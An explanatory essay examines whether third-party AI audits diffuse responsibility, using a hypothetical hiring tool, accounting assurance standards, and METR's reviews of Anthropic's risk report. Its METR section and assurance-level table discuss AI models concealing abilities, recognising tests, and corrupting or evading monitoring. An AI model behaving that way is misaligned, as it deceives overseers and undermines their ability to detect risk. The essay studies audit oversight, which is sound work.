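# Will third-party AI audits diffuse responsibility rather than improve safety?

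## What a third-party AI audit is and what it means to diffuse responsibility

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, by a body that is neither the system's maker nor its customer. The idea comes from older fields, where outside accountants check company books, laboratories test children's toys and inspectors visit nursing homes, so that people who cannot check for themselves can rely on someone who has. Outsiders have the same reason to want checks on AI. Much of the information about a system's safety is confidential, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret, so a hospital or an insurer has little to go on except the company's own account.

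Supporters expect audits to catch faults that companies miss or would rather not find. Sceptics fear that when several parties share the job of keeping a system safe, each will do a little less of it and be able to blame the others after an accident.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of policymakers, companies and advocates who want independent assessment, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. Yet no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* There is also no agreement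 on what auditors are responsible for or whom they answer to.

### The parties and what passes between them

In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) builds a tool that scores job applications. A hospital group (the deployer) buys the tool to screen applications for nursing posts, and its recruiters (the users) work with the scores every day. An audit firm has examined the tool and passed it. The person harmed is a nurse whom the tool scored too low for an interview, and the regulator is a government agency that enforces discrimination law.

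The hospital pays the developer for the tool, and the developer pays the audit firm for the audit. The developer also gives the auditor access, on terms that the two of them settle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent case for audits of the most capable systems, observes that developers who give assessors access typically do so under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The developer gets the full report, and the hospital may get a summary. The nurse may not know that software scored her at all. She has no contract with the developer or the auditor, and she paid neither of them.

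The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a company that screens job candidates, by reading its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and organisations that audit AI, reports that critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

### First, second and third parties

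ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard on the subject, sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation does so, and ISO counts government agencies among these. In the hiring case, the developer's fairness team would do the first-party audit, the hospital could do a second-party audit before signing the purchase contract, and the audit firm did the third-party audit.

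Not all AI researchers follow this usage. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls an auditor under contract to the company a second party, and reserves "third party" for those with no contractual tie to it. By that definition, ORCAA's work for HireVue was a second-party audit, while the model third-party audit is the one by ProPublica's journalists, which showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, stay closer to ISO's usage. They count a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit as third-party, and they note that work by journalists and academics is not conventionally considered an audit. They also warn that a consultant paid by the company may be called a "third party" and still provide no external oversight.

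The definition of a third-party audit matters in practice. When the screening company pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit" that it had funded and its own employees had co-written, many researchers protested in an open letter.

ISO's broader sense suits the question of responsibility better, because auditors with inside access to a developer usually work under a contract, and much of the trouble starts with those contracts. Independence is then a separate question, and a matter of degree. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) measures it by who controls which systems the assessor sees, what questions the assessor may ask and what becomes public, and by whether the assessor hopes for a long relationship with the company. Amodei's proposed evaluators would do well on access, with as much as Anthropic's own risk teams, and would have a right to publish. But Anthropic could still redact proprietary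 or security-sensitive material, though not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would work among its staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### Audit, evaluation, certification and inspection

An audit differs from other examinations because it uses set criteria. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence to determine how far an organisation meets a set of requirements. Suppose the criterion for the hiring tool is the "impact ratio", the rate at which it selects one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. American tests for hiring discrimination generally flag a ratio below 80 per cent. If the tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 27 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 27/30, or 90 per cent,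 and the tool passes.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it, so an evaluation doesn't need a pass mark. A researcher who counts how often the tool misreads foreign diplomas has evaluated it, and may have learned more than the auditor did, but has not determined whether it meets a requirement. Evaluations can still lead to fixes. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

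Certification is a third party's formal statement about the thing examined. The international vocabulary standard, as reproduced on Gaia-X's *Certification* page, defines it as "third-party attestation". An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end without one. In a government inspection, the state sends and pays the inspector, who can rely on legal powers where a commercial auditor relies on a contract. Raji and colleagues found that because agencies are short of staff, inspections more often begin with a complaint or a judgement of risk than with a rule that everyone must be inspected.

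People in the field often use these terms interchangeably, as Bogen complains. This is risky for anyone relying on them, because a developer can truthfully announce that outsiders have "evaluated" its model even if the model failed.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose the audited tool has learned to mark applicants down for gaps in their work history. The hospital rejects the nurse, who took two years off for cancer treatment, along with other applicants who had been ill. The audit firm's calculations were correct. It compared results by sex and race, as its contract specified, but the criteria did not include illness.

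Responsibility is the duty to take care beforehand. The developer had a duty to find out how its tool treats gaps, the hospital to check how the tool treated its own applicants, and the auditor to competently perform the tests it took on. Accountability is the duty to explain one's actions afterwards, and liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm. Each can exist without the others. The hospital might fully explain its decisions without owing damages, and the developer might settle a lawsuit without explaining what happened. If the auditor was careless, its client might be able to sue even though the nurse could not.

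The term "accountability" is also used in different ways. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor is accountable to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. Applying this account requires settling who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) adds that an answer requires someone able and willing to give reasons and someone entitled to ask for them.

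Their own example closely resembles the nurse's. A human resources employee relies on software that rates candidates, though nobody has trained her in its limits and her managers press her to use it for every case. She can truthfully tell a rejected candidate why she relied on the rating, but her account is worthless because she does not know that the software was unfit for that post. The managers who made the important choices owe the candidate no explanation. If the software had passed an audit, she could truthfully say so, but that would not explain why this candidate was rejected.

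### Dividing, transferring and diffusing

Several parties can share a task without taking less care. Responsibility is *divided* when each party has a clear part. For example, the developer tests the software, the hospital tests it on its own applicants, and the auditor computes the ratios. If something goes wrong, one can find out whose part it was. Responsibility is *transferred* when one party takes over another's part. The hospital might stop its own tests because the auditor has agreed to run them, and if the auditor is better at testing, the nurse is safer than before. Responsibility is *diffused* when the parties together take less care, as when the hospital stops testing because there has been an audit, but the auditor never agreed to run those tests. It can also be diffused when everyone is as careful as before but it is less likely that anyone will answer for the harm.

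A transfer of responsibility can become diffusion without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would make due diligence cheaper, because businesses and public agencies could rely on shared assessments instead of attempting their own. This transfer makes sense for a hospital with no AI specialists. But the proposed audits cover developers, not companies that only deploy other people's models, and Brundage and colleagues say that high-risk settings will need separate assessments. If a hospital drops its own assessment because a shared one exists, and overlooks the need for a separate one, nobody assesses how the model is used there.

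Even without an auditor, companies in a supply chain can easily blame one another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes how a company that builds on someone else's model can blame a fault on the supplier's latest update, while the supplier blames the way the company integrated the model. An audit gives them another way to deflect blame. The developer can say it passed the audit, the auditor can cite the limits of its contract, and a hospital using the system can cite both the developer and the auditor.

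Careful drafting of roles would help, up to a point. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives a formal proof that when parties decide one after another, and each contributes meaningfully to the decision, more than one of them will be responsible in some cases, however their roles are drafted. Two responsible parties can still both be careful and both be held to account.

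### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for asking what each person caused and did willingly. He rejected the two usual approaches of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole body.

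Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem of many hands to computing and listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. The problem of many hands arises inside a company where no one person makes every development decision, among groups that write different modules, between programs that depend on one another, and between software and hardware. Machine learning has added more hands. Cooper and colleagues point to developers who build on another company's general-purpose model, itself the work of many people. They still consider tracing a harm to its source a technical challenge that people can meet.

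An auditor seems to add one more party to those who share responsibility, but this may not make responsibility harder to assign. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, proposes to remedy diffuse responsibility by adding overseers who would answer for monitoring an organisation's structure, so that when it fails again "we will know whom to blame". Oversight must be their only task, and neither their mission nor their interests may conflict with it. Adding layers of overseers tends to duplicate the work and raises the question of who oversees the last layer.

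His example of how this fails is the credit rating agencies before the 2007 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell, and an agency that withheld good ratings could expect to lose the client. Moody's earned nearly half its revenue from rating such securities in the year before the collapse.

Today's AI auditors do poorly on Thompson's conditions because no agreed standard defines their task and the companies they examine commonly pay them. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, acknowledge the payment problem and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Until somebody fixes both problems, an AI auditor looks more like a rating agency than like the overseer Thompson had in mind.

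### Less care and less harm

Audits can diffuse responsibility and improve safety at the same time. Even if developers and deployers take less care because they expect an audit, total harm may still fall.

An audit can make a developer less careful and still improve safety. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 80 of every 100 serious faults, so 20 reach the public. An auditor is then added who catches half of whatever the developer misses. If the developer tests as hard as before, 10 faults reach the public. If it relaxes and catches only 70, 15 reach the public, which is still fewer than with no audit. The total rises above 20 only if the developer catches fewer than 60. If the developer misses a share *m* of faults without an audit and *n* with one, and the auditor catches a share *a* of those that remain, then fewer faults reach the public as long as *n*(1 − *a*) is smaller than *m*.

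The outcome depends almost entirely on *a*. The auditor in the nurse's case looked only at sex and race. If the developer had already checked those thoroughly, the audit would catch almost nothing new, and even slightly less care elsewhere would leave applicants worse off.

The calculation also assumes that the amount of use stays fixed, but supporters of audits hope it will grow. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to bring wider adoption. If 15 faults get through instead of 20, each use is a quarter safer, but total harm still rises if use grows by more than a third.

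Audits need not make developers less careful. The same paper suggests that a developer who expects an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier, and that auditors who work with several companies can carry good practice from one to the next. The first suggestion is a conjecture about incentives, and until someone measures the effect, it is about as plausible that developers would take less care because they expect an auditor to catch their mistakes. Even where an audit reduces harm, it can make it harder for the remaining victims to establish who is responsible. Fewer nurses might lose an interview to a faulty score, but each who did would have three organisations to question instead of two.

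## What an AI audit report asserts and what it disclaims

Before testing began, the hiring tool's developer and its audit firm agreed to compare results only by sex and race. An audit report reflects several such choices, and the auditor does not make all of them.

### From scope to publication

An audit begins with a decision about which systems the auditor will examine, for which risks and over what period. A company that pays for its own audit has a large say in that decision. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the thing examined and still wrong about the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A developer may run many versions of a model and show the auditor the best-behaved one. It may change the system after the audit, for instance by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous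 together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes part of software that carries out long chains of actions. Or the company may protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal. In each case, a reader who applies the auditor's true finding to the whole company is misled.

The parties also need criteria. For hiring tools, discrimination law supplies a rough one, the 80 per cent ratio. The makers of the most advanced models largely write their own. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria instead of confirming that a company met the ones it chose.

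The developer then decides what the auditor may see. "Black-box" access lets the auditor only send the model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does, while "white-box" access lets the auditor study the model's internal workings. The developer can separately grant or refuse each of the other sources, such as training records, reports of past incidents and interviews with staff.

Within those limits, the auditor chooses what evidence to gather and takes the rest on trust. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, drawing on the company's report, the model's published documentation, outside research and METR's own measurements. Some of this checking is mundane. That May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as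 negative.

The auditor writes the conclusion, usually after the auditee has seen a draft. Brundage and colleagues favour giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and they expect companies to be able to fix problems before the results come out. Fixing faults is much of the purpose of an audit, but the public may never learn about those fixed before publication. METR dealt with this in May by publishing two reviews, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. It recommended the original to readers.

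The auditee usually has the most control over what gets published. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's reasons for keeping some material private are that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training.

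METR has tried to make redaction less damaging by telling readers whether the missing material mattered. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators state that, unless otherwise noted, nothing redacted was important to their conclusions, though readers cannot check this themselves.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

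ISAE 3000, accountants' international standard for examining things other than past financial statements, sets out two levels of assurance an auditor can give, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively: in our opinion, the company complied with the criteria in all material respects. For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and states the conclusion negatively: nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company did not comply.

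For the hiring tool, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might obtain the raw records of who applied and who got through, test whether the records were complete, and recalculate the ratios. An auditor giving limited assurance might ask the developer for its ratios, question the staff who produced them, and look for inconsistencies in the figures.

The statement "nothing came to our attention" is more reassuring when the auditor looked harder. Suppose 20 of every 100 hiring tools have a serious fault, and auditors never raise false alarms. An auditor who would spot 8 of the 20 faulty tools passes 92 tools, of which 12 (about 13 per cent) are faulty. A more thorough auditor who would spot 18 passes 82 tools, of which 2 (about 2 per cent) are faulty. Both auditors can truthfully write that they found no fault in the tools they passed.

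### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and takes less of what it says on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
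|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box use of several versions of one system, plus a little non-public information | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; practice that departs from the paperwork; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view inside key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
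| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

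The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level, the auditors report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This has the same negative form as an accountant's limited assurance. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and compares written policy with what staff do. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors make a positive statement that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this deployment.

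Even so, an auditor at either of these levels is much more likely to catch a mistake than a lie. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to uncover most concealment only from AAL-3 upward, where they also require someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit. They intend AAL-4 for cases where the parties deeply distrust each other, such as checking whether the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

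In January 2026 they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but conceded that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. In October, Anthropic began to give six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is far more access than AAL-1 calls for, but whether the work reaches AAL-2 depends on how much METR checks for itself.

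### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR did not have that access for the review it published on 20 October 2026. It reviewed one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August that assesses the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. That part covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low and supported this with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also listed as limitations that the models might hide more, and recognise tests more often, than it believed.

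In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with the conclusion as their best guess. They think the risk was low as of July mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They call the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

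This makes the agreement fragile. If the models were safe in July because they were weak, readers can infer almost nothing from that finding about a stronger model released in November.

The reviewers also saw examples that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about this monitoring, and could not check whether METR had interpreted the missing examples correctly.

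Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review falls short even of AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, the level at which an auditor runs tests on the system. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but altered no conclusion.

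A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public sees only the reviews that the company lets through, and reviewers know as they write that the company could stop them. The stated terms were better for readers in a review published two weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

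METR's May review showed a similar gap between its conclusion and its view of the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It wrote that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In both cases, a headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out most of what METR had found.

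### Declining to conclude and limiting liability

When METR writes that it cannot rule something out, it is describing its evidence. Accountants formally call this a *disclaimer of opinion*. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence and thinks the undetected errors could be both serious and widespread must decline to give an opinion or, where the law allows, resign. If the possible errors are serious but confined to one area, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, which approves everything except that area. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds the accounts seriously wrong throughout gives an *adverse* opinion.

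Brundage and colleagues cite this standard in proposing that auditors draw "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal of access. Their proposal seems harsher than the accountants' rule, under which a client who withholds records gets a qualified opinion or no opinion. If the developer of the hiring tool refused to hand over its records of rejected applicants, the hospital would learn from an auditor following ISA 705 that the question of discrimination was still open, not that the tool was discriminatory.

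A *liability disclaimer* limits what the auditor will answer for, even when the audit's conclusion is firm. British accountants commonly write that they accept responsibility for an audit only to the client company and its shareholders as a body. In the United States, accountants who examine a technology supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy issue a SOC 2 report, which AI developers also buy. The standard wording restricts use of the report to the supplier, its customers and some other parties, such as regulators, who know enough to interpret it. The hospital could probably rely on the audit of the hiring tool under the American wording, but not under the British. Neither wording includes the nurse, though whether a court would hold her to that is a separate question.

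When Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, the government said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any AI system as safe, because the available techniques might not justify so definite a verdict. This caveat is about evidence, like METR's, but it is more cautious, since METR does give an overall judgement of the risk and then explains how weak the support for it is. The institute has no power to block a release, so the developer makes that decision.

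### Evasion or honesty

A sceptic would see these qualifications as a way to take credit for an audit while avoiding blame. An auditor would reply that leaving them out means claiming more than anyone knows. A rough way to tell who is right in a given case is to check whether the caveats are specific and whether they shrink when the auditor sees more evidence, as honest caveats should.

METR's caveats do fairly well on this test. They are about particular weaknesses, and several are embarrassing to the company that granted the access. METR (2026) said in a June progress report that deeper access had let it bound risk without caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

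Liability disclaimers fail the test because a firm can attach the same paragraph to its best audit and its worst. That doesn't make them dishonest. An auditor paid $500,000 to examine a model with hundreds of millions of users could not compensate them all if it missed something, and without some limit on liability, perhaps few firms would take the work. But these disclaimers protect the auditor's finances, and readers shouldn't mistake them for candour about the evidence.

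Narrow scope is the hardest to judge. The nurse's auditor accurately described what it had tested. But if it accepted the contract knowing that the tool's treatment of illness was the likelier problem, the engagement as a whole was evasive. Someone who read only the report could not tell, because it doesn't include the negotiations over scope.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own view and notice when a company has hired an overly friendly evaluator. She accepts that limited staff and the need to protect companies' intellectual property will always keep this evidence incomplete. When her own team investigated a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, it published a description of its methods but not the prompts or code it had used. Published evidence would help readers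 decide whether a caveat was fair, but it would do less for those who never see the caveat. A hospital choosing a hiring tool, for example, may see only the word "audited" in the developer's brochure.

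## What readers believe an audit promises

A hospital that sees "audited" in a developer's brochure has to guess what the auditor checked. Its managers may assume that the auditor looked for every kind of unfairness, or that the tool is safe to use on their own applicants. Accountants have faced the same problem with company accounts for half a century. They call it the *expectation gap*, the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it believes they deliver.

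### Three versions of the gap

The lawyer Carl Liggio introduced the phrase "expectation gap" to the accounting literature in 1974, in an article that called the gap "the accountant's Waterloo". He defined it as the difference between the levels of performance that accountants and the users of accounts each expected. The American accountants' institute later set up the Cohen Commission to study auditors' responsibilities. In 1978 the commission compared what the public expects or needs with what auditors can and should reasonably expect to accomplish. It found a gap and concluded that users were not mainly to blame for it.

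Neither definition allows for an auditor who simply does bad work. If accountants and users agree on what an audit should involve, Liggio's gap is zero, even if no auditor does it. Porter (1990), in *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, therefore compared society's expectations with auditors' performance as society perceives it. This doctoral thesis from New Zealand, which Porter turned into a much-cited article in 1993, splits the gap into three parts:

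- *Unreasonable expectations* are duties that don't fit the auditor's role in society, or that would cost more than they are worth.
- *Deficient standards* are duties that people can reasonably expect but that no law or professional standard requires.
- *Deficient performance* covers duties that auditors already have and, in the public's view, do badly.

To measure the parts, Porter mailed a questionnaire listing 30 possible duties to auditors, company officers, analysts, lawyers, journalists and members of the public. It asked whether each was already a duty of auditors, if so how well they performed it, and whether it ought to be one. Porter then sorted the duties people wanted into the three parts. A duty counted as deficient performance if law or professional standards already required it and respondents thought auditors did it poorly. A duty that wasn't required went into one of the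 other two parts, depending on whether it suited the auditor's role and was worth its cost. Guaranteeing that the client is financially sound, for example, is an unreasonable expectation.

Half of the gap came from deficient standards, 34 per cent from unreasonable expectations and 16 per cent from deficient performance. So about two-thirds of the gap would have remained even if every New Zealander had fully understood what auditors can do.

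These shares vary by country. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews 88 articles, most of them surveys. Among them, a 2017 survey from Libya found almost the same split as Porter, but in a British survey unreasonable expectations were the largest part. The gap can also shrink. In Britain, closer monitoring of auditors and wide public discussion of their work narrowed both the unreasonable and the performance parts, while both parts grew in New Zealand, which had less monitoring and discussion. The standards part narrowed in both countries because new standards included duties that people already expected of auditors.

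The shares also depend on what the researcher considers reasonable. If the public expects auditors to detect fraud, a researcher who thinks detection is worth its cost will blame deficient standards, while a more cautious one will call the expectation unreasonable.

### Who misreads audits

ACCA (2019), an international accountants' body, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries, and only 34 per cent correctly identified a financial auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes.

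The most common misunderstanding is about fraud. In an American survey of investors that Quick cites, 47 per cent wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71 per cent wanted absolute assurance that there was no fraud. Under auditing standards, auditors provide only reasonable assurance. The standards also state that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud hide it.

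Readers also tend to assume that an audit covers more than it does. They take a clean opinion on the accounts as a sign that the company is healthy or well managed. They believe the auditor checked everything, though auditors usually check samples, and they believe figures printed outside the audited statements were audited too.

Experience and training help readers understand what an audit promises, but expertise in a related field doesn't guarantee that they will. A Dutch survey found a wider expectation gap among bankers than among company managers. American judges and jurors, who may have to decide whether an auditor was careless, differ sharply from auditors about what auditors are supposed to do. A German survey found that even auditors were not completely familiar with the concept of reasonable assurance.

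### Teaching readers and lengthening reports

One remedy is to teach people what an audit is. Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, tested this on business students in Dublin. They gave students a questionnaire of true and false statements about auditors' duties, independence, liability and reports at the start of the academic year (428 responses) and again towards the end (390 responses). Third-year students who had not chosen the optional auditing module served as a control group. Students who had taken an auditing module or course between the two questionnaires misunderstood significantly less on all four subjects, and the other groups did not improve in the same way.

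This is decent evidence that a course works, but one of the researchers taught it, and the students had a year of lessons that a hospital's purchasing manager will never have. Quick considers education promising but concedes that nobody can educate millions of readers. In another study of students, *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance*, those with the most education in auditing were the most sceptical of auditors' performance, so education may shrink one part of Porter's gap while enlarging another.

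The second remedy, a longer report that explains what the auditor did, has had mixed results. Longer reports tend to correct misunderstandings about the matters they discuss, but in a British study of MBA students, these reports also raised expectations about matters they left out. In a web experiment in Germany, explaining the scope of the audit and the separate duties of auditors and managers did not narrow the gap between auditors and users of accounts, compared with a traditional report.

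A more specific addition to the audit report worked better. Auditors of many companies now have to describe "key audit matters", the points in the accounts that needed most of their attention. Quick reports a 2019 experiment by Kachelmeier and colleagues in which disclosing such a matter made readers think the audit gave less assurance. If this carries over to AI, a sentence naming the weakest part of the evidence would do more to correct readers' expectations than a page on the general limits of testing, though only for people who open the report.

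### Sorting the duties of an AI auditor

Fisher and Naylor (2016) applied Porter's three parts to financial reports on the internet in a New Zealand survey. AI is a harder case, because sorting expectations into these parts depends on auditors' existing duties, and AI auditors have few fixed ones. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, note that Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI, so auditors had to plan the objective, scope and timing themselves. Where there is no statutory audit, an AI auditor's existing duties are mostly those set out in the contract.

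The placings in this table apply Porter's test by argument. No survey has measured them.

| What a reader may expect | Part of the gap |
|---|---|
| The model cannot cause serious harm | Unreasonable expectation |
| The auditor would have caught a developer who lied | Unreasonable in a short audit with little access; otherwise deficient standards |
| The company follows its own safety policy | Deficient standards |
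| The auditor tested the version now in use | Deficient standards on the day of the audit; unreasonable later, unless someone keeps checking |
| The auditor looked for the likeliest kinds of harm | Deficient standards |
| The auditor did the agreed tests correctly | Deficient performance, if readers think the auditor did not |

Readers may believe an audit promises that a system will cause no serious harm. Ema and colleagues list possible harm to the user among the questions an AI audit might address. That question is worth investigating, but no auditor could honestly rule out harm, because tests can reveal a danger but cannot cover every use that customers will find for a model. Readers can reasonably expect the auditor to have searched for named harms by methods that would probably have found them.

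Brundage and colleagues think auditors would need years of deep access to uncover most concealment. That access would cost too much to pass Porter's test for the maker of a hiring tool. It would probably pass for a company whose models might help someone build a weapon, but no rule requires it.

*Safety policy.* Checking whether a company keeps the promises in its safety policy fits an auditor's role, though one could object that this is the board's job. Accountants already test whether their clients follow their own internal controls. A leading developer can also afford an audit at Brundage and colleagues' second level, which includes this check. Once a law or contract requires the check, an auditor's failure to do it properly counts as deficient performance rather than deficient standards.

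Readers can reasonably expect an audit to cover the version customers are using at the time, because confirming this takes little effort compared with the value of knowing it. Expecting it to cover later versions is harder to defend. Developers regularly retrain AI systems that are already in service, as Ema and colleagues point out, and an auditor can't vouch for a version that didn't exist yet. Readers can still expect the report to give the version and the date, and the developer to stop advertising the audit after a major change. Porter's scheme leaves out this last duty because it covers only what people expect of auditors.

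The auditor of the nurse's hiring tool could have checked, at little cost, how it treats illness by submitting pairs of applications identical except for a two-year gap in one work history. The audit firm might reply that the nurse expected too much, since its contract never mentioned illness. In Porter's terms, that reply confuses the duties an auditor has, which are all the contract settles, with the duties people can reasonably expect.

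Readers expect the auditor to run its tests correctly, and this is the only expectation in the table that an ordinary contract already covers. If the firm had miscalculated the ratios, people would blame the firm rather than the public's misunderstanding of auditing.

Under this classification, an explanatory leaflet would help the hospital with the first expectation and parts of two others. For most of the rest, its managers could reasonably expect the work to be done, and their only mistake would be to assume that it had been.

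### What a label does to trust

Few people affected by an AI system will read an audit report, so some researchers have tested whether a certification label could tell them the result. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 matched to census figures. The survey asked about trust in AI and willingness to use it in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label significantly increased both trust and willingness, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but they were harder to reassure about how well the system worked.

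Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) got a weaker result in *In Seal We Trust?*, an online experiment whose analysis they preregistered before collecting data. Seals did not increase trust in the AI system overall, but they did among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals to certify verification, a check of the system against its specification, which was also the kind of seal they understood least.

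The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they used different labels and asked different questions. Neither shows whether the trust was deserved. Testing that would require showing people labels on good and bad systems and checking whether they could tell what each label covered. An effect that grows with the stakes is welcome if the audit was thorough, but if it was narrow, people will rely on it most when a mistake would harm them most. If trust depends on who issued the seal, a developer has a reason to hire a famous auditor for a narrow audit.

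### HireVue and audit-washing

HireVue's use of its audit is the best-known example of that worry. In January 2021 the company announced that ORCAA, a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of algorithms, had found that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. In the same announcement, HireVue said it had stopped analysing candidates' faces in video interviews, which had been criticised for years.

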